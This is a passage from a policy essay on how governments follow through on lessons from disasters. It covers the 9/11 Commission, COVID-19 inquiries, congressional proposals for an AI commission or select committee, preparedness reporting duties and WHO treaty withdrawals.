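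After their official funding ended, the commissioners raised private money to keep lobbying through the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. In December 2005 it gave the government a D or an F on 17 of the 41 recommendations. When Democrats took control of Congress in 2007, they extended the previous majority's reform. Their first bill in the new House was to carry out more of the recommendations, and Bush signed a version of it that August. The law also made the government disclose its total spending on national intelligence, which Congress had refused to require in 2004.

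The director's office and the counterterrorism centre have since survived several changes of party in the White House. They also had money, staff and a role in the daily work of government, so the commission's bipartisan origins are only one possible explanation for their survival. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the 2004 act created on another of the commission's recommendations, has done much worse. It had no working quorum for years after Congress made it independent in 2007, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum again.

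### Why there was no COVID-19 commission

Several members of Congress proposed a COVID-19 commission modelled on the 9/11 Commission. The most promising version came from Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, who led the Senate health committee. Their PREVENT Pandemics Act included a 12-member independent task force to investigate the origins of the pandemic and the government's response. The committee approved the bill by 20 votes to 2 in March 2022. Party leaders then removed the task force but kept most of the rest of the act, which Congress passed that December as part of a large spending bill.

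Both parties had reasons to avoid a full inquiry, which would have embarrassed each of them because the pandemic had begun under Trump and continued under Biden. Biden's White House did not press for one while it was still managing the response. Many Republicans cared most about whether the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and what US health officials had known, while many Democrats wanted to examine Trump's decisions. Republicans were also about to take over the House, where they could run an investigation on their own terms.

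Even a carefully balanced commission can fail under such conditions. In May 2021 the House passed a bill for a commission on the attack on the Capitol, with five members from each party and a subpoena rule like that of the 9/11 Commission. The bill won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60.

Without a national commission on COVID-19, the US had a private inquiry and a partisan one. Zelikow had been preparing for a commission since early 2021, with a team of experts and money from several foundations. When none was created, the team became the Covid Crisis Group and published *Lessons from the Covid War* in April 2023. The group's 34 members had interviewed nearly 300 people but could not compel anyone to talk or release documents. The House's Republican-led subcommittee on the pandemic had subpoena power. Its final report, in December 2024, concluded that the virus had probably come from a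 laboratory, and its Democratic members published a separate report.

Britain chose a statutory inquiry. Prime Minister Boris Johnson promised one in May 2021, under pressure from bereaved families, and set its terms of reference in June 2022. The Inquiries Act 2005 allows a minister to start an inquiry without a vote in Parliament and allows its chair to demand evidence from the government. In 2023, the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid handing over Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages and lost.

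| | 9/11 Commission | Covid Crisis Group | UK Covid-19 Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Act of Congress | Private experts and foundations | Prime minister, under a standing law |
| Members | Five appointed by each party | 34 experts | One retired judge |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | No | Yes |
| First main report | 20 months after its creation | About two years after planning began | Two years after its terms were set |

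The UK inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, published her first report, on preparedness, in July 2024, two weeks after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. Her second, in November 2025, criticized the decisions of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. By then the inquiry had cost more than £190 million, and it planned more reports into 2027. It has been thorough, but the government cannot wait that long to decide what to do about the next pandemic. Hallett also has no power to make ministers carry out her recommendations.

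The main advantage of the British arrangement is that a law on inquiries already existed, so ministers could set up an inquiry without a new agreement between the parties. Congress needed a new agreement, and by the time it considered one, both parties knew what an investigation might find. A law requiring an inquiry after any disaster above a certain size would avoid this problem, because neither party could know when passing it whose failures an inquiry would expose.

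### A commission or a select committee for AI

Baird proposed an AI commission in October 2026, citing the 9/11 Commission and an earlier one that reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. Their first report, due within six months, would cover the federal government's role and capabilities, the responsibilities of companies that develop or deploy AI, information sharing about risks, and agreements with other countries, including China. Baird wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies and a government safety review in the meantime.

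Baird's proposal is broader than the 9/11 Commission, which investigated one plot and took 20 months. Tama's findings favour a narrow mandate, but the proposal's four subjects cover most of AI policy. An inquiry into a single event, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, would be closer to the 9/11 model. The proposal also differs in giving seats to sitting committee leaders and AI companies. Committee leaders could help turn the report into law, but they have their own jurisdictions to protect, and companies would be helping to write rules for themselves. The proposal does not mention subpoena power, which a commission would need if a company refused to share its records of an incident.

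Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado instead wants Congress to set up a select committee of its own members, devoted only to AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that he put the idea to both candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, in November 2026. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, where Baird is a senior fellow, also supports a joint committee. The paper's main concern is AI systems that automate AI research.

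The case for a new AI committee resembles the 9/11 Commission's argument about homeland security. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) counted at least ten hearings on AI between March and mid-2023, spread over eight committees or subcommittees. The opposition is also familiar. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee, told reporters he would want to see the specifics. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", although he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk.

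In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not taken a position. Lawmakers had still not decided on a new Senate committee three days later, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

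A select committee is easier to create than a commission. Each chamber can set up its own by resolution, whereas a commission created by statute needs the president's signature, and Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. But a select committee is more vulnerable to a change in the chamber's majority. House Democrats created a committee on climate change in 2007, and Republicans closed it after they won the House in the 2010 elections. Democrats created another in 2019, and it ended when Republicans took over again in January 2023. House select committees also usually lack the power to send bills to the floor, so the standing committees would probably still write the law.

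Democrats will need Republican votes whichever body they choose. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The Senate majority is four votes short of the number needed to end debate. To override a veto with everyone voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

Democrats have argued for months about how much to concede for those votes. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted a compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation, with a leading House Democrat undercutting a bipartisan draft. By November, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, was reportedly considering going ahead without her Republican co-author. But two Democrats and a Republican now lead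 a House caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures and inform Congress's response. As an informal group, the caucus has no power to demand evidence.

### Delay and empty compromise

Critics of commissions say that politicians appoint them to look busy. Congress has already studied AI several times. In 2023 Representatives Ken Buck, Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo proposed a national commission of 20 experts, but the bill never became law. Fox News' *GOP Rep. Ken Buck discusses push for new AI commission* quotes Buck's complaint that Congress was moving "too slow". A bipartisan Senate group led by Schumer recommended in a 2024 report that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years. Hickenlooper now says there is a perception that "we haven't done anything".

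A House task force on AI with equal numbers from each party produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024. The task force called it "unreasonable" to expect immediate action from Congress, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. The Center for AI Policy complained in its *Hill Op-Ed* (2025) that the word "catastrophic" appeared only once in the report's 273 pages, in a footnote. Thirteen months after the report, the task force's Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, was still promoting bills to carry out two of its main recommendations. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* names them as a shared computing resource for researchers and a permanent legal basis for the federal centre that evaluates AI models.

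The task force's members were sitting legislators with no disaster to explain, so by Tama's account it was unlikely to achieve much. An earlier commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, achieved more, also without a disaster. Congress created it in 2018, with several technology executives among its members, and later wrote many of its proposals into defence laws. But these were largely proposals to spend more and compete harder with China, and getting Congress to restrict what AI companies may do would be much harder.

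The need for unanimity can also leave a report with little content. The 9/11 commissioners reached agreement partly by avoiding judgments about whether Bill Clinton or Bush was more to blame. Those judgments mattered little to their main proposals, which concerned the structure of government. On AI, the disagreements are about what the law should require. The Associated Press lists proposals for mandatory incident reports, continuous independent evaluation and a way to shut systems down, and finds no consensus on which could pass, or on whether federal law should override state rules. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the framework the White House published in March. That might win Republican votes, but the framework's five aims are to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship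 and teach people to use AI, and none of them deals with an AI system that its developer cannot control.

Congress has occasionally arranged for a commission's proposals to take effect by default. From 1988 it used commissions to choose which military bases to close, since no member would vote to close one at home. Once the defence secretary or the president had approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. Five rounds closed more than 350 installations. The Medicare payment board had a similar default but never made a proposal, whereas the base commissions had a short, defined task and finished before their opponents could organize. Congress had also agreed in advance that some bases should close. It has made no comparable decision about AI, so a commission would first have to persuade it that companies need binding rules.

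## Mandatory reporting on the state of preparedness

A commission usually reports once and disbands. Legislatures also require regular reports on how ready the government is for an emergency, so that somebody notices when supplies expire or posts stay empty. The reports cost little, and few legislators oppose requiring them. Before COVID-19, outside reviewers often found the weaknesses in pandemic preparedness, but governments could accept their findings for years without fixing much.

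### How a reporting duty works

The law requires an agency to measure its readiness at regular intervals. Someone outside the agency checks the result and publishes it, and a named body has to respond by a set date. Without regular measurement, nobody can tell whether readiness is declining. Without an outside check, the agency evaluates itself. If the result stays secret, only the people responsible for a problem know about it, and if nobody has to respond, they can ignore it.

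The United States does not even fully measure its preparedness. CDC gives states and other jurisdictions grants to build and maintain their ability to respond to health emergencies. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the health secretary, says that CDC does not collect information on whether these jurisdictions have the capabilities it expects, or where they fall short. Congress therefore knows what it spends on the grants but not how prepared the recipients are, and nobody could tell how much preparedness the country would lose if Congress cut the grants by a tenth.

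### Health emergencies on GAO's high-risk list

The head of an agency that receives a GAO recommendation must tell Congress within 180 days what the agency has done about it, but the agency does not have to carry it out. GAO also keeps a list of "high-risk" government operations, those most vulnerable to waste and mismanagement or most in need of reform. It added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies in January 2022. The Associated Press (2022) noted that a listing carries no immediate penalty and is mainly a signal for Congress to pay attention.

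GAO had made 115 recommendations to the department on health emergencies over more than a decade. According to Healthcare IT News' *Congressional watchdog calls HHS approach to public health emergencies 'high risk'*, the department had carried out 33 of them (29%) and 72 were outstanding. Many of these were recent, since 49 concerned COVID-19. But GAO counted 91 open recommendations in April 2023 and 83 in January 2025, so the backlog was larger three years after the high-risk listing than at the time of the listing.

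GAO rates each high-risk area on five criteria. The table compares the first ratings for health emergencies, from GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025), with those for unemployment insurance, which GAO added to its high-risk list five months after health emergencies.

| Criterion | Health emergencies | Unemployment insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Partially met | Met |
| Capacity | Partially met | Partially met |
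| Action plan | Not met | Met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Partially met |
| Demonstrated progress | Not met | Partially met |

The Labor Department published a plan for unemployment insurance with 53 actions in April 2024. By December it had completed 20 and started another 27. The health department told GAO in September 2024, more than two and a half years after its own listing, that it had put two offices in charge of the problem. It had also written a new emergency plan but had no plan for correcting the weaknesses GAO had identified. One possible reason for the difference is that fraud in unemployment programmes during the pandemic had probably cost $100 billion to $135 billion, which Congress could not easily ignore.

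GAO's figures for the health department as a whole look better. By January 2026 the department had carried out about 70% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government. These figures cover every subject, including Medicare, and count minor and major recommendations equally. The department has been slower to carry out the recommendations GAO considers most important. It carried out four in the year to May 2025 (GAO 2025) and four more in the following year. At that rate, the 38 that remained would take more than nine years.

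Repeated reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) did not get a national network for tracking health threats built. The first pandemic preparedness act, passed in 2006, gave the Department of Health and Human Services two years to build one that worked in near real time. GAO reported in 2010, a decade before COVID-19, that the department had not built it, and reported the same in 2017 and 2022. In 2025 GAO was still asking for a plan with specific actions.

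### Countries that grade themselves

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 countries, require each government to report on its ability to detect and control outbreaks. Governments score themselves every year. Participation was unsatisfactory at first, according to *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*. In 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) added the Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign and domestic experts assess a country and publish the results. Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, explain that this evaluation is voluntary and should happen every four to five years. A government can therefore meet its reporting obligation without any outside check on its scores.

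Governments have rated their own preparedness higher than outside evaluators have. Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, compared 108 cases in which a country had both a self-assessment and an outside evaluation in the same year. Both methods rate each capacity from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to a 100-point scale. In 2016–17, governments scored themselves an average of 20 points, or one level, higher than evaluators did. The gap fell to 8 points in 2018–20 and 6 points in 2022–23. Countries in the middle of the scale disagreed most with their evaluators.

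The narrowing may mean that governments became more candid, but WHO also rewrote both sets of questions over this period to make them clearer and more alike. Bishowkarma and colleagues all work for WHO, which runs both systems. Their sample also contains only governments that invited evaluators, and a government expecting evaluators that year has a reason to score itself carefully. The results reveal little about countries that have never had an outside evaluation. (AI developers that test their own models have a similar incentive to be generous.)

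### Did the scores predict COVID-19 deaths?

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking of preparedness, put the United States first and Britain second. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* recounts that many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. Both countries then suffered heavy losses. Early studies found that countries with higher scores had somewhat more COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports weak positive correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the external evaluations.

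These comparisons were unfair to countries with high scores, which tend to have older populations and to record deaths more completely. The results also depended on timing. For major EU countries and Britain, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, and compared them with what each country would have suffered at US death rates:

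ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (*u* × *p*)

Here *u* is the US COVID-19 death rate in an age group, *p* is the number of people in that group in the country being compared, and the sum covers all age groups. A ratio above 1 means a country did worse than the United States after adjusting for age. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. After adjusting for national income, a score five points higher on the 100-point index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

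The result did not hold when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist*. They attribute this to those models relying more on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. Some of the researchers worked for the index's sponsor, so independent confirmation would be valuable. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when rich countries were compared only with each other, and emerging economies likewise. The index may therefore partly measure wealth and competent government. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the death ratio had a correlation of −0.60 with the rating for government effectiveness, but only −0.12 with the rating for exercising response plans, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

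In *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found that, across 91 countries, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths from familiar communicable diseases but not from COVID-19. They suggest that evaluators mainly checked whether a country had laboratories and procedures, not whether it could expand them quickly.

All these studies compare countries. None tests whether a falling score within one country means that more people there will die in the next pandemic, which is what a legislature worried about decaying preparedness needs to know. A decline can still be worth investigating, but the evidence is too weak to treat the total score as a forecast.

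### Exercise Cygnus

Unlike a checklist, an exercise can test whether plans work together. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic with more than 950 participants. The organizers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic. They were also concerned about whether care homes and home-care services could support patients whom hospitals discharged early to free beds.

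The final report in 2017 listed 22 lessons. The government kept it secret until October 2020, five months after a newspaper published a leaked copy. By June 2020 officials had dealt fully with only eight of the lessons. Work on them had lost staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which at one point occupied 56 of the 94 people in the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team. Because the report was secret, neither Parliament nor care providers could object to the delay.

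Cygnus did lead officials to draft a pandemic influenza bill, which the government used as the basis for the emergency law that Parliament passed within days in March 2020. Once drafted, the bill needed little further attention, whereas preparing social care would have required money and years of work.

Even complete follow-up on Cygnus would have left gaps, because the exercise began several weeks into a simulated influenza pandemic, too late to test whether the country could contain a new virus. A smaller exercise earlier in 2016 had simulated a MERS coronavirus outbreak and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but the government did not publish the report on it until 2021.

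### Following up the UK inquiry

Heather Hallett's first report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in July 2024, tried to prevent another Cygnus. UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* lists its ten recommendations. Five of them deal with testing and scrutiny:

- The four governments of the UK should hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years.
- After any emergency exercise, they should publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it.
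- Each government should report to its legislature at least every three years on the risks, the advice it has accepted or rejected, and its progress.
- People from outside government should challenge the plans.
- An independent body, created by law, should assess preparedness across the UK and advise on what is missing.

Hallett called the independent body the most important of her ten recommendations. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), she argues that preparedness failed in large part because no permanent body had been responsible for assessing it. She wanted an interim version operating by July 2025, before Parliament had passed the necessary law.

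Her deadline produced replies from all four governments on 16 January 2025, two days early, but it could not make ministers accept outside scrutiny. Although the UK government agreed with the report "broadly", *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) lists the independent body among several proposals that ministers avoided.

The follow-up also depends heavily on the government's own account. In June 2025, the UK Government (2025) marked Hallett's recommendation on reports to Parliament as closed, less than a year after she had made it. She had called for reports at least every three years, so nobody could yet know whether ministers would keep producing them. Since January 2026, the government has tracked its progress on a public dashboard. UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry implementation dashboard user guide* defines only two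 categories, "open" for recommendations on which work is under way and "closed" for those the government has fully carried out, so neither fits a proposal that ministers have declined.

The work was still incomplete in late 2026. In its July update, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), the Scottish Government promised further work on outstanding recommendations and another report before the end of November. The UK government had another 19 recommendations to track from Hallett's second report. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has said it will monitor progress itself, but it will eventually close. In 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to follow up public inquiries, which could at least continue the work after each inquiry closed.

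### Late and unread reports

Congress requires far more reports than its members can read. In 2014 the *Washington Post* counted 4,291 reports due to Congress that year. Congress had already tried to reduce the number with a 1995 law that ended many regular reports after about four years unless Congress chose to keep them. A reporting duty can thus expire like any other reform. Since 2022 another law has required agencies to submit most such reports for publication on a single website, which makes them easier to find but doesn't ensure that anyone reads them.

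Agencies also miss their deadlines. A 2014 law required states to report deaths in custody, and required the Justice Department to report to Congress by the end of 2016 on how to reduce them. A Senate investigation found in 2022 that the department did not expect to finish before 2024. The law allowed the department to cut up to 10% of a federal grant to states that failed to send complete data. It had not used that power, although GAO had found nearly 1,000 deaths missing from a single year's records.

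Other reports arrive on time but contain little. Thomas Birkland has argued that many "lessons learned" reports are "fantasy documents", a term the sociologist Lee Clarke used for plans that reassure people but could not work. Agencies write them soon after a disaster to show that they have done something, often before anyone can know what went wrong. Writing down a lesson also doesn't prove that anyone has changed how they work. The Cygnus report, by contrast, was candid but was hidden from people who might have acted on it.

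### What makes a report hard to ignore

Britain has a stronger model in climate policy. The Climate Change Act of 2008 limits the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five-year periods. An independent committee reports to Parliament on progress each June, and ministers must reply by 15 October. Because the limits are law, campaigners could also go to court over the government's plans for meeting them. The High Court ruled the plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024, and ministers had to write new ones.

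The same committee reviews how well the country is preparing for floods, heat and other effects of climate change. The act sets no numerical limits for these preparations, which the committee has repeatedly found inadequate. Cutting emissions had other advantages, including cheaper renewable power, so the indicator alone doesn't explain the difference. But a minister can dispute what "inadequate" means more easily than whether emissions exceeded a legal limit.

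A preparedness law could copy this arrangement with a few fixed indicators, such as the share of stockpiled doses still in date or the time it takes to test a set number of samples. Keeping the same indicators for years makes decline visible, although agencies will concentrate on whatever is measured. Unannounced exercises would make it harder for them to focus only on the indicators, and an outside body should choose the scenarios and report the results. Ministers or agency heads should have to reply by a set date and give reasons for anything they reject.

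The report's findings should also affect funding or powers. GAO suggests that Congress hold hearings, write recommendations into law or withhold funds. Withholding funds is risky, because a health department that fails a test may need more staff. PAHPA already provides for cuts to a state's preparedness grant when it misses benchmarks, starting at 10% and rising to 25% after repeated failures. A better rule might release money to fix specific problems after a first failure and transfer control of the work to another agency after a second. Either would require CDC to collect the information on state capabilities that, according to GAO, it lacks.

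## International commitments when states withdraw

A treaty makes a government answerable to other governments as well as to its own legislature. After COVID-19, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) amended their rules on reporting outbreaks and adopted a new Pandemic Agreement. The United States, traditionally WHO's largest donor, then left. WHO still operates, with about a quarter fewer staff, but the Pandemic Agreement is not in force as of early December 2026.

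### What a treaty adds to domestic law

Most treaties that allow a state to leave require notice, often a year. During that time the state is still bound, and other members can try to change its mind. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Other states may trust a state's promises less after it leaves. Many treaties also divide costs by a formula and set up a secretariat, a permanent staff that keeps collecting data and calling meetings when governments change.

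In the United States, a treaty can be easier to abandon than a statute. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, and the Supreme Court has never ruled that they need Congress's consent. In 1979 the Court dismissed a suit by members of Congress over President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. A reform that rests only on a treaty therefore lacks the protection of the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block a law's repeal. If Congress has also passed a law to carry out the treaty, that law normally stays in force after the president withdraws from the treaty.

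### How often states leave

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Some were routine, as when a state left an old labour convention because it had joined the replacement. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer argues that the right to leave makes governments more willing to accept demanding terms, because they can get out if the terms prove harmful. But he argues that it also makes each promise less reliable and lets powerful states bargain by threatening to leave.

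Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 intergovernmental organizations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), they found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, when an important member had already left, and when the organization had fewer democratic members. Nationalism generally did not explain the exits. In a later book, they add that governments often use exit, or the threat of it, to demand changes, and that leaving damages a state's reputation.

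WHO fits part of this pattern. Argentina announced its exit in February 2025, two weeks after President Trump ordered the United States to leave, but a year later WHO's board had received withdrawal notices from only those two countries. The historical rate may still be a poor guide to the present. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies at once, although many were UN offices or expert panels rather than separate organizations with their own members.

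### Two exits from WHO

WHO's constitution has no exit clause. Its drafters left one out because they thought a universal organization would make the world safer from disease, a WHO lawyer explains in Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*. When the US Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved a right to leave. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) quotes the two conditions: a year's notice and full payment of what the US owes for the current fiscal year.

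The one-year notice period kept the United States in the World Health Organization once. Trump gave notice in July 2020, and President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2021, before the year was up. Trump signed a new order on 20 January 2025, the UN received the notice two days later, and the US government says the exit took effect on 22 January 2026. A year's notice gives voters a say only if an election falls within it, and a president who gives notice in his first week still has three years left in office when it expires.

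The payment condition failed. The United States had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, about $260 million, and the administration denied that it had to pay before leaving. WHO had no way to collect the money. According to TAG24's *World Health Organization to decide on US withdrawal in May*, the board took no position on the exit when it met in February 2026, and Israel was the only one of its 34 members to speak about it. That spring WHO still described the US notice as awaiting consideration by its governing bodies, but KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* counts 193 members without the United States.

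The UN received Argentina's notice of withdrawal from WHO on 17 March 2025, although Argentina had never reserved a right to leave. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, "noted" the notice and resolved that no further action was desirable. TAG24's *Argentina takes another big step in WHO withdrawal* reports that the Assembly used the same language in 1950, after the Soviet Union and six other states said they were no longer members. When those states resumed participation, WHO asked them for only a token payment for the years they had missed. With this wording, the Assembly avoided deciding whether Argentina was entitled to leave, which makes it easier for a later government to return.

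### What survived the largest funder

WHO gets its money from dues, which members owe under a formula based mainly on national income, and from voluntary gifts, which donors usually tie to particular projects. The United States' withdrawal affected these two sources very differently.

The American share of the dues was 22%. In February 2025, WHO proposed to plan its budget without that share instead of passing it on to other members, and to raise everyone's dues by 20%, as members had been discussing before the US notice. The Assembly approved the increase that May. Income from dues should then be:

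(1 − 0.22) × 1.20 = 0.936 of its previous level

WHO's draft figures imply a fall in dues from about $574 million a year to $537 million, so the increase replaced most of the American dues. China's yearly bill rose from $87.6 million to $137.8 million, partly because its share of the formula grew. China is now the largest payer of dues, but its voluntary giving remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

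Nothing replaced the voluntary money in the same way. American support for 2024–25 came to nearly $1 billion, and dues made up only about a quarter of that (Health Policy Watch, *WHO Director General Appeals Once More to United States to Reconsider Withdrawal*). Other donors were also cutting their aid. WHO reduced its core budget for 2026–27 from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, and lost 2,371 of its 9,401 staff. These figures come from 林 (2026), *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on Reuters and a Korean newspaper. 林 also found no record of China paying any of the $500 million it had promised 17 months earlier. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called 2025 the hardest year in the organization's history, but by September 2026 he was denying that WHO was in crisis or planned another round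 of cuts (RIA Novosti, *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет*, 2026).

UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had more experience with withdrawals. The United States left it in 1984, came back in 2003, stopped paying in 2011, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. UNESCO found other donors during these absences, and by 2025 the United States provided only about 8% of its budget.

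| Source of money | Who sets the amount | What happens when a donor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | Members jointly, by a formula | The others still owe their shares, and can vote to raise them |
| Pledges | Each donor | Projects that depended on the donor shrink or close |
| Pandemic Fund | Each donor, usually for several years | Grants already financed continue, but later rounds have less money |

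The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, depends almost entirely on pledges. By October 2026 it had received 35% of the $8.5 billion it needed for the year, and its workforce had fallen from 20,000 in 2024 to just under 12,000, according to The Straits Times' *Asked to ‘do the impossible’*. That is a cut of about 40%, compared with 25% at WHO. The comparison is rough, because UNHCR relied more on the United States and WHO is also funded mostly by voluntary contributions. Dues cover only about a quarter of WHO's core budget, even after the increase.

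The Pandemic Fund, which donors set up at the World Bank in 2022, pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers in poorer countries before an outbreak, which the bank's pandemic bonds could not do. The fund offers some protection in the short term because a donor that loses interest cannot easily take back money it has paid in, but no one is obliged to give more. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in outside funding for preparedness. The fund's first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, came to $885 million. The next rounds will be harder to finance if aid continues to shrink. In November, a senior WHO official presented an estimate that health aid in 2030 would be 55% below its pandemic peak (UA.News' *By 2030, health assistance could fall 55% from the pandemic peak*).

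### Health regulations that bind by default

The International Health Regulations require governments to report dangerous outbreaks. A change to the regulations binds every party that does not reject it by a deadline. This unusual rule helps the regulations survive, because reforms can take effect even when governments are slow or indifferent.

The World Health Assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and added commitments on finance and access to medical products. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the amendments threatened American sovereignty, although WHO cannot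 order a country to close its borders or vaccinate anyone. Italy and Israel also announced rejections, and Austria objected provisionally because its parliament needed more time. The amendments took effect for most other countries on 19 September 2025.

A state that rejects an amendment normally stays bound by the older text. A state that leaves WHO does not necessarily leave the International Health Regulations, since Liechtenstein and the Holy See take part in them without being WHO members. A government hostile to WHO could in theory leave the organization but keep reporting outbreaks and receiving warnings from others.

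### Where the Pandemic Agreement stands

The Pandemic Agreement has the opposite default, binding only the states that sign and ratify it. The Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. To reach agreement, negotiators left the hardest subject, "pathogen access and benefit sharing", to a later annex. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Countries where outbreaks are likely to start want those benefits guaranteed, while countries with large drug industries want access to samples without heavy obligations on their companies.

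Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for a campaign group that follows the talks, found that in September governments were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what a country must do when it finds a new pathogen. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports progress on both pathogen access and benefit-sharing, with three more rounds planned for January, February and March and a vote due in May 2027.

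No state can sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts its annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. As of early December 2026, the agreement therefore has none of the 60 ratifications it needs to take effect. WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed 40, took 20 months from opening for signature to entry into force. If the Assembly adopted the annex in May 2027, the Pandemic Agreement would at that pace enter into force in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began.

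The agreement's withdrawal article follows the one in the tobacco treaty. A state may give notice once the agreement has bound it for two years, and its exit takes effect a year after the notice is received, or later if the state chooses. Each party is therefore committed for at least three years, which is long enough to get past some elections but shorter than one American presidential term.

### Would stronger terms have helped?

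George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments comply with most treaties only because the treaties require little. Their argument applies fairly well to the Pandemic Agreement, which has no penalty for a government that hides an outbreak. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was tougher. Its members agreed to stop trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later to pay poorer members' costs of complying, and every UN member eventually joined.

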